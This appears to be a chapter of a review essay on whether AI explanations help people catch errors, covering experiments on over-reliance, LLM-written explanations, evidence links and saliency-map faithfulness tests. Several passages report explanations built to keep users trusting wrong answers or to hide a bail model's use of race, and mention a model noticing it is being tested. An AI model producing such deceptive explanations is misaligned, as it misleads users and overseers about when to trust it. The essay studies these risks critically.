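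Explanations still helped on balance because the advice was usually right. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, explanations would lower the average score only when the model was right less than about 44% of the time. But even with explanations, students averaged about 71 points, while someone who always put all 100 points on the AI's preferred diagnosis would have averaged about 73. The students who saw explanations did better largely by coming closer to copying the AI. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident, which they estimate would raise the net gain from 3.2 points to 3.8. They calculated this from the experiment's results and have not tested it.

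### Whether checking is worth the effort

Psychologists have often attributed over-reliance to bias, such as a tendency to stick with the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, not necessarily consciously, and accept the answer if checking isn't worthwhile.

Suppose a person expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, earns 50 cents for each right answer, and would always find the right answer by checking. Checking is then worth roughly 10 cents (0.2 × 50). At $4 for 20 minutes, the basic rate in most of Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of work. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth just over half a second of work. An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it lets people check within the time it is worth, but not if using it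 takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because judging a review was already easy and following a written argument about a logic question took about as much effort as answering it.

Five studies tested the account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. The main kind of explanation highlighted the AI's route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

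In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes with 10, 25 or 50 squares to a side, seeing either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with the highlighted route. On small mazes, the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted. It didn't help on medium mazes either, though they had expected it to. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate. The estimated effect on accepting wrong suggestions was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If that is in log odds, as its size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were almost six times as high without the route.

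The second study made explanations harder to use. Another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong suggestions on medium and large mazes than the people who had seen the route highlighted, and no fewer than people with no explanation. This suggests that merely having an explanation did not make people more trusting. Eiband and colleagues (2019), cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, had found the opposite with a recommendation system. In their study, explanations containing no information raised trust nearly as much as real ones.

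In the third study, the suggested route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. The explanation is also odd, because a system that could detect which part of its route was illegal could have searched for another route.

In the fourth study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, and the highlighted route again helped. In the fifth, 76 people chose repeatedly between working without an explanation for 100 credits and working with one for less. The number of credits they would give up measured how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

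The studies are good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward, but weaker evidence that real explanations will reduce it. The researchers had earlier registered plans for two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early because no large effect appeared. They think this was because five paragraphs were almost as easy to search as one, and many participants reported skimming or searching for key words. That fits their account, but it also means the predicted effect appeared only after they switched to a task where an explanation could save a lot of work.

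### What an explanation has to show

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 200 people decided cases of widely varying difficulty, some with explanations showing which features the model had used. On easy cases, the explanations reduced over-reliance on the model. This benefit shrank as the cases got harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may even have increased over-reliance. These results seem at first to contradict the maze studies, where explanations helped only on the hardest mazes.

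The difference lies in what the explanations showed. A person can follow a highlighted route through a maze without being able to solve it. A list of the features a model relied on helps only someone who already has a good idea of which features should matter and what the answer should be. People have that idea on easy cases and notice when the list is strange, but on hard cases they don't, so a strange list may look as reasonable as any other.

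Fok and Weld argue that, in general, explanations improve decisions about individual cases only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the certificate of a hard computational problem. It may take an enormous search to find out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone given such a colouring can check it by looking at each connection. When a person can check a model's answers this easily, the two can do better together than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person, because the model does the searching and the person catches its mistakes.

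Some answers are easier to verify than others. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, a route that crosses no walls proves that it does, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Some tasks hardly allow verification at all. For example, no explanation available today lets a judge check whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the answer lies in the future. Predictions about reoffending, medical predictions and judgements about reviews are among the most common tasks in the experiments.

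Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answer.

| | Results | Person and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not | 24 | 3, which also did so without explanations |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and it is not always obvious which explanations count as verifiable. For example, they count written reasons for answers about long texts as unverifiable in an experiment where the reasons didn't help, and as verifiable in an interactive version that did help. A stronger test would have other people rate how easy each explanation is to check before anyone runs the experiment. The maze studies come closer to this, since the researchers varied how hard the explanations were to check and recorded most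 of their predictions beforehand.

On this account, the person deciding has little need for an explanation that accurately describes the model's computation. A route that leads out of the maze proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults or predict how a model will behave on new data. People who aim at understanding have such uses in mind, and experiments on single decisions provide little evidence about them. But the account is discouraging for the doctor with the X-ray, because a highlighted patch of lung does not prove that the patient has pneumonia. At best it can show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and most clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not benefit from such a warning.

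Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and recommend that the field move from explaining opaque models after the fact to verifying their outputs. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance. This kind of verification differs from following a route through a maze to check it. The proposal is close to the reliabilists' position and, like it, leaves the doctor to decide whether to accept the system's answer about a particular patient.

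### Making people think first

If people accept wrong advice because they don't stop to check it, a designer could make them think before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to make it lower in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait before the suggestion appeared, or ask to see it. Taken together, these three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance compared with just showing explanations.

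People liked the most effective devices least, which matters to companies that want customers to keep using their products. The devices also mainly helped people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, so forcing may do the least for those who most need it. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing also made people accept fewer correct suggestions.

The loss from rejecting right answers can easily outweigh the gain from catching errors. Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, and a forcing device lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points. People catch two more errors but reject eight more right answers, for a net loss of six right answers. Forcing would still be worthwhile if missing an error were more than four times as serious as rejecting a right answer, as it might be when a doctor can order another scan but cannot undo a missed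 cancer. For a device to improve accuracy, the extra answers it led people to reject would have to be mostly wrong.

Asking people to decide before they see advice doesn't guarantee that they will resist wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard, and Khanna and colleagues had all their students do it by dividing 100 points among possible diagnoses. After seeing wrong advice, students who had started with the right diagnosis still moved more than half of their points away from it. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell how much worse the students would have done without it.

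### How far the results reach

Most of the participants were crowdworkers with little at stake, who judged mazes, cars or buildings for a few dollars in sessions of perhaps 15 minutes. If people weigh the effort of checking a model against the benefit, they should check more when more is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this effect when they raised the bonus, though they warn that 50 cents is a poor model of a medical decision. Wrong advice also misled the clinicians and medical students in the two diagnostic experiments, who knew far more about their task. But they were judging cases on paper, so they could not check the model by examining the patient again, calling a colleague or ordering another test, none of which requires an explanation.

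The experiments also gave people long runs of similar items, and the AI was often wrong. It erred in 20% of the mazes, about 27% of the Chinese students' cases and half of the car valuations. Models used in hospitals or banks may be wrong far less often. If an AI errs in 2% of cases instead of 20%, the expected gain from checking any one answer is a tenth as large, and over-reliance could become more common even though each mistake does just as much harm. People who work with one system for years might learn where it tends to fail, or they might stop checking. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show which happens, and most gave people no feedback to learn from.

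The explanations were also sometimes better than real ones. In the mazes, a wrong suggestion always came with a route that passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could see the mistake. A real model's wrong answer often comes with reasons that look as good as those for a right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found in pilot studies that small changes to the screen, such as a progress bar or a name for the AI, altered the results. So a result from one website may not carry over to another, let alone to a hospital ward.

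Clinicians on a ward have less time than the participants in any of these experiments. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, found that clinicians had no time to go through feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

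## Do language models' explanations help people catch errors

Language models often explain their answers without being asked, and a clinician with no time to study a list of features can still read a paragraph of explanation. But a model can explain a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. People rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

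Explanations like these give reasons for believing an answer, but they may have little to do with how the model produced it. People often assume otherwise. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses described, at least partly accurately, how it had reached its answers. An explanation is faithful if it does describe this accurately. Even an unfaithful explanation could help someone catch an error if they can check the reasons it gives, as people could check the highlighted routes through the mazes.

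### Hard exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that most readers could not solve. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, had got four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right.

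Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's full written reasoning, or trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what most AI companies show their users. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, which the researchers produced by telling a second model to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

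Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. In their view, only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own figures do not support this. The figures are the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right. Since half of all the answers were wrong, we can work out how many wrong ones people accepted. For example, readers of the trace accepted 76 of every 100 right answers, and 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right. Out of 200 answers, they therefore accepted about 131 (76 / 0.579), of which about 55 were wrong.

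| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

People who saw the trace accepted 15 more of every 100 right answers than people who saw no explanation, but only about two more of every 100 wrong ones. (Another of the paper's tables gives the acceptance rate for wrong answers as 54% in both groups.) Judging by the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, the trace helped people tell them apart as much as the two-sided explanation did, and even the one-sided explanation was better than none. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest,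 at 47%, among people who saw no explanation, although the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47% figure to those people knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation, which implies that the explanations gave the other groups useful information.

The trace and the two-sided explanation led people to make different mistakes, so the better choice depends on how often the model is right and how harmful each mistake is. If the model were right 80% of the time instead of 50%, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, readers of the trace would judge about 70% of the answers correctly and readers of the two-sided explanation about 65%. The two-sided explanation would still be preferable if missing an error were much worse than rejecting a right answer.

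All of these comparisons are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the difference between two groups in the share of wrong answers accepted would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the largest such difference in the table is 12. For overall accuracy, the margin is about 10 points and the largest difference is less than seven. The true margins are wider, since each person made several judgements and everyone saw the same four of the eight problems. Only the rise in right answers accepted, from 61% to about 75%, is distinguishable from chance, and only barely. The experiment therefore can't establish that traces inform people, but it gives no good reason to believe that they merely persuade.

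Participants said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the one-sided explanation, which a different model had written afterwards. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, and judged 56% of those answers correctly. When they called the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. A trace that readers can't follow may therefore be a useful warning that something has gone wrong. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

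### Lay people and doctors

A larger experiment found that written explanations increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier gave advice that was right for 10 of each person's 12 photographs. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced its prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

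| Shown with the photograph | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations gave the best overall result because the classifier was usually right. Compared with showing only the prediction, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for a worse classifier, written explanations would lower average accuracy only if that classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. As in many earlier experiments, people with help did worse than the classifier alone, averaging 75.8% correct against its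 83.3%.

The wrong explanations often applied a real diagnostic rule to an ambiguous feature, and rarely described things that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, a recognised warning sign. A lay person can confirm the mismatch by looking at the mole, but does not know that a harmless mole can also be lopsided.

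Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Working alone, the doctors put the right disease first 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported that the study found the prediction alone improved their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation improved it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

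Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient because wrong advice did not lower their accuracy as it did lay people's. But the doctors started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, while the lay people started at about 70%. The researchers also warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable. In both groups, wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own diagnosis.

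The best result for written explanations comes from a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation by GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. Such explanations may help radiologists because they can check each step against the scan.

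But part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when the researchers asked it to explain step by step, and in 75% when they asked only for a diagnosis. The benefit over the plain diagnosis was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold once they adjusted for differences in the radiologists' backgrounds.

### Sources that people can open

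A reader who can't judge the reasons may still be able to look up the facts. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both.

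| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. Links alone made people accept right answers more often and wrong ones less often, as a good checking aid should. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

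People who had links but no explanation answered only 53% of questions correctly, barely better than guessing. One reason is that they seldom opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the assistant was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Most of their answers in these cases were still wrong, even though the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate.

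In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims of the kind professional fact-checkers investigate. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty, and participants could open the two documents the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

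Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people accepted the verdicts. Warren and colleagues attribute these results to the evidence, and point out that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see what an answer is based on.

That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. Rejecting a verdict was also unusually easy, because participants chose between using it and doing more research, so someone with doubts did not have to commit to the opposite answer. The researchers had first asked people whether each claim was true, but changed the question because people in trial sessions read the documents and ignored the AI. Those sessions may be better evidence that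 people will check for themselves when they have the documents.

In both experiments, people seem to have used explanations in place of some checking. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Kim and colleagues found a smaller drop in checking, from 28% to 25% of cases when the answer was right, which could be due to chance. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also wanted the names of the sources, which the researchers had hidden. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and trusted it more if it contained statistics.

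In everyday use, few AI answers include a link to a source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges between people and AI assistants that users had shared publicly or agreed to have recorded. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant reply, 31.9% contained words that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is too high because the word search picked up false matches, and the second may be too low because the records leave out some links that users saw. Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one. In 28.7% of their replies, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it, often by asking the same model whether it was sure, which gave them no independent evidence.

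Better access to evidence may also change what people think without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that breaks an AI system's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers, and marks any it can't support. They tested it on 26 researchers who were editing text written by a language model. The researchers trusted the model less with the tool than with ordinary citations, but they changed no more of its text. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, this result is unsurprising, because someone warned about an unsupported claim still has to fix it.

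### Contradictions and counter-arguments

Some explanations contain evidence that the answer is wrong. ChatGPT's explanation for the claim about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not two-thirds. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

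Those figures compare three questions with nine others, and the questions may have differed in other ways. Seven in ten people also accepted the answer despite a contradiction that needed no special knowledge to spot. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That might help with the models they studied, but readers would get fewer warnings from a model that contradicts itself less often, and its remaining wrong answers could be harder to catch.

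Designers can ask a model to argue against its own answer instead of waiting for it to contradict itself. In the exam experiment, readers who saw such two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. But a model can produce objections to right answers as easily as support for wrong ones. In one example from Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who can't do the calculation has no way to tell such a list from a real objection.

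Listing alternatives did not clearly help the radiologists either. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, those who saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification, were right only 2.5 percentage points more often than those without help, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's first choice on these lists was right in 65% of cases, so this group got worse advice as well as more possibilities to consider. In the fact-checking experiment, people accepted slightly fewer wrong verdicts when the explanation pointed out conflicts in the evidence (32%, against 36% without an explanation), but this difference could also be due to chance.

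An objection is more useful if it appears only when there is reason for doubt. Language models carry some information about how likely they are to be right, but it may not show in what they write. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compares people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who read a model's default explanations overestimated the model's accuracy.

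One way to use that information is to have a model answer a question several times. If only eight of ten attempts agree, the majority answer is less secure than if all ten do, and the other two provide an argument against it. When every attempt agrees, there is no counter-argument to show. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its answer will still look certain, so this method can miss the errors that a person most needs to catch.

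### Adjusting explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used counter-arguments of this kind in one of the experiments in *Adjust for Trust*. The experiments varied the explanation according to how much a person trusted the AI at the time. Participants worked through 30 problems, which were school science questions for lay people and diagnoses for doctors. They answered each problem, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. Then they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

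Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes on the next problem. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed them a supporting explanation when their trust was below 5 and, when it was above 8, a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong.

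Across several settings, they report up to 38% less inappropriate reliance (the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance added together) and up to 20% better accuracy. Both figures cover only moments of low or high trust when the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Supporting explanations at low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the setting, and counter-explanations at high trust reduced it by 19% to 36%. Showing either kind all the time worked less well.

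Most of these experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled, but the approach also worked with LLaMA 3.1, a small language model from Meta. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times. They used its most common answer as the advice and an attempt that reached a different answer, if there was one, as the counter-explanation.

| Answers to science questions | Same help for everyone | Help adjusted to trust |
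|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers right when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Some of the effect may have come from slowing people down. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer, and this also reduced over-reliance. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust, so supporting explanations probably help them for some other reason.

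The method depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI. Participants reported their trust after every problem, when they had just learned whether the AI was right. Few people would put up with reporting it that often at work, and a doctor may not find out for weeks whether the AI was right. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways of estimating trust from how the session had gone. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and all five were poor at detecting when trust was high or low.

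Adjusting to the level of trust also ignores whether the trust is warranted. Someone may have low trust because the AI has been wrong all morning, and a run of supporting explanations could then lead her to abandon a sound judgement. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may likewise be reasonable when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They suggest that later systems compare a person's trust with the AI's actual performance. To make that comparison, developers would need the kind of track record that reliabilists ask for.

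A system that can detect falling trust could also be used to prop it up. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) showed more than 200 people explanations designed to preserve trust in wrong answers, and they trusted those answers nearly as much as right ones. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using their method to manipulate people, and want developers to tell users when a system is estimating their trust.

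## Which methods describe what the model really computes

Fan and colleagues could write explanations that kept people trusting wrong answers because the explanations didn't have to match how the model had reached its answers. Such explanations can mislead people even when nobody means to deceive them. Suppose engineers damage the X-ray model, but the highlighted patch looks the same. A doctor who relies on the patch will trust the damaged model as much as the original, so her trust isn't warranted. She doesn't understand the model either, because she is predicting its outputs from something that has no effect on them.

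People who judge interpretability by its results have less need for explanations that describe what the model really computes. A route out of a maze proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. But many of the tasks they care about concern the model itself, such as finding out whether it noticed that it was being tested. For those tasks, an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's computation is useless at best.

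### Testing by changing something

Nobody knows what the correct explanation of a large network's output looks like, so researchers test faithfulness by intervening. They can change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. They can also change what the explanation marks as important, which should alter the output, or what it leaves out, which should not. If the doctor's software highlights a patch of lung, covering that patch should lower the model's probability of pneumonia, and covering the corner of the film should make no difference.

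One test of this kind is rarely enough to show that an explanation describes what the model computes. A chest X-ray with a grey square over the lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the output might change because the image is strange rather than because the model relied on the covered area. An explanation that passes one test might also fail another.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

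For images, attribution methods give each pixel a score. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class such as "bird" and x is the pixel's value. It measures how much S would change if the pixel changed slightly. Maps of raw gradients look noisy, so researchers devised variants. One of them, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network and tends to produce crisp outlines of the object in the picture.

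In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each step. By the last step the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that described its computation should have looked completely different. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM produced almost the same maps throughout.

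In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a model or training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. A person who sees the outline of a bird naturally concludes that the network responded to the bird. On an X-ray, the same program would trace the heart and ribs neatly, whatever the model had learned.

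Some methods gave mixed results, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one. Its map still showed a recognisable bird after Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in several blocks of layers with random values. But some pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it, and vice versa, which a person comparing the two maps could easily have missed. When the researchers took those signs into account, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once.

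A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), reports that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so that a map could highlight the wrong object. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When a photograph has only one prominent object, almost any map will highlight it, which may partly explain why the maps from trained and random networks had looked so alike. The paper found no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

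Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, finds that the maps change a good deal when the weights change, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion goes too far, because a program that used the weights only as a seed for random noise would also produce a different map for every network, and its maps would mean nothing. The test can show that a method's maps don't depend on the weights, but a method that passes may still misdescribe the model.

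### An accurate imitation can mislead

Researchers also commonly check how often an explanation, treated as a small model of its own, gives the same output as the model it explains. They call this rate fidelity. If B is the model, E the explanation, and L(E, B) the share of cases on which they disagree, then fidelity is 1 − L(E, B).

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about whether to trust a model. In an invented example, a model refuses bail to every defendant of one race, and in the data all the defendants of that race, and no others, live in the north of the city. The explanation "refuse bail to anyone from the north" matches the model on every case in the data. Only an intervention reveals the difference. If someone changes a defendant's race in the file but not the address, the model's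 output changes but the explanation's prediction doesn't.

They then tested such explanations on people who worked in law and criminal justice. They built a bail classifier from readable rules, some of which used race and gender. They adapted an explanation program so that its explanations could not mention race or gender and favored features the experts would want to see, such as earlier failures to appear in court. The program was still designed to match the classifier's outputs as closely as it could. Experts who saw the resulting explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as experts who saw the classifier's own rules.

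A ratio that large is possible only if at most about one in ten experts trusted the classifier after reading its real rules. So the experts judged well when they had the relevant facts, which the explanation left out. A company could also leave out such facts without misstating any prediction.

LIME is somewhat less likely to give weight to a word that merely tends to appear alongside an important one, because it removes words at random and so breaks up many of the correlations between them. However, this means it tests the model on garbled texts that nobody would write.

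### Models simple enough to read

The bail experiment fits Cynthia Rudin's advice to use models that need no separate explanation in high-stakes work. Afroogh and colleagues present the reasoning behind this advice as a dilemma. If a simpler model used to explain an opaque one matched everything it computes, the original would no longer be opaque, and people could use the simpler model instead. If the simpler model doesn't match, it is either unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the same rules that produce its output.

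Like the gas law, an explanation can leave things out and still be right about the question at hand. But the user of an opaque model can't easily tell whether the explanation is right, a worry that a readable model removes.

Whether a more interpretable model is less accurate depends on the problem. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, describe iterative random forest, which is easier to interpret than an opaque network but harder than a short list of rules. The method trains several random forests (collections of decision trees) in a row, each time giving more weight to the features that mattered before. It then looks for features that keep appearing together on the same path through a tree. It repeats the process on resampled data and keeps only the combinations that recur. On a task about how human cells process RNA, it scored 0.51 on a scale where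 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary random forest, and used fewer features.

A study of an inherited heart disease also tested the proposed gene interactions through blinded expert review, a test that few explanations of neural networks have faced. The researchers mixed in mid-ranked and random interactions as controls, and biologists reviewed them all without knowing which were which. If an expert found every interaction plausible, including the random ones, that would show only that experts can explain anything. Sanchez and Yu present the method, iterative random forests, as the gold standard for their own system of grading interpretation methods. Its high marks are unsurprising because its development inspired that system, but the blinded review is still good evidence.

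Readable models run into limits of scale. The heart study had more than a billion possible combinations, and Sanchez and Yu grant that very large pools of candidates still strain the biologists who have to review them. In experiments that Lakkaraju and Bastani cite, people simulated a model less accurately as its explanation got longer. A page of rules is enough to decide bail, but not to write a computer program or summarise a patient's history. Rudin's advice is practical for a hospital predicting deaths from pneumonia, and people found the asthma problem by following something like it. But anyone who needs a language model has to choose between imperfect explanations and none.

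### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning has an advantage over a heat map because it can be part of the computation. A language model takes its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. But the network also does a lot of computation between one word and the next, and nothing guarantees that the important parts appear in the text.

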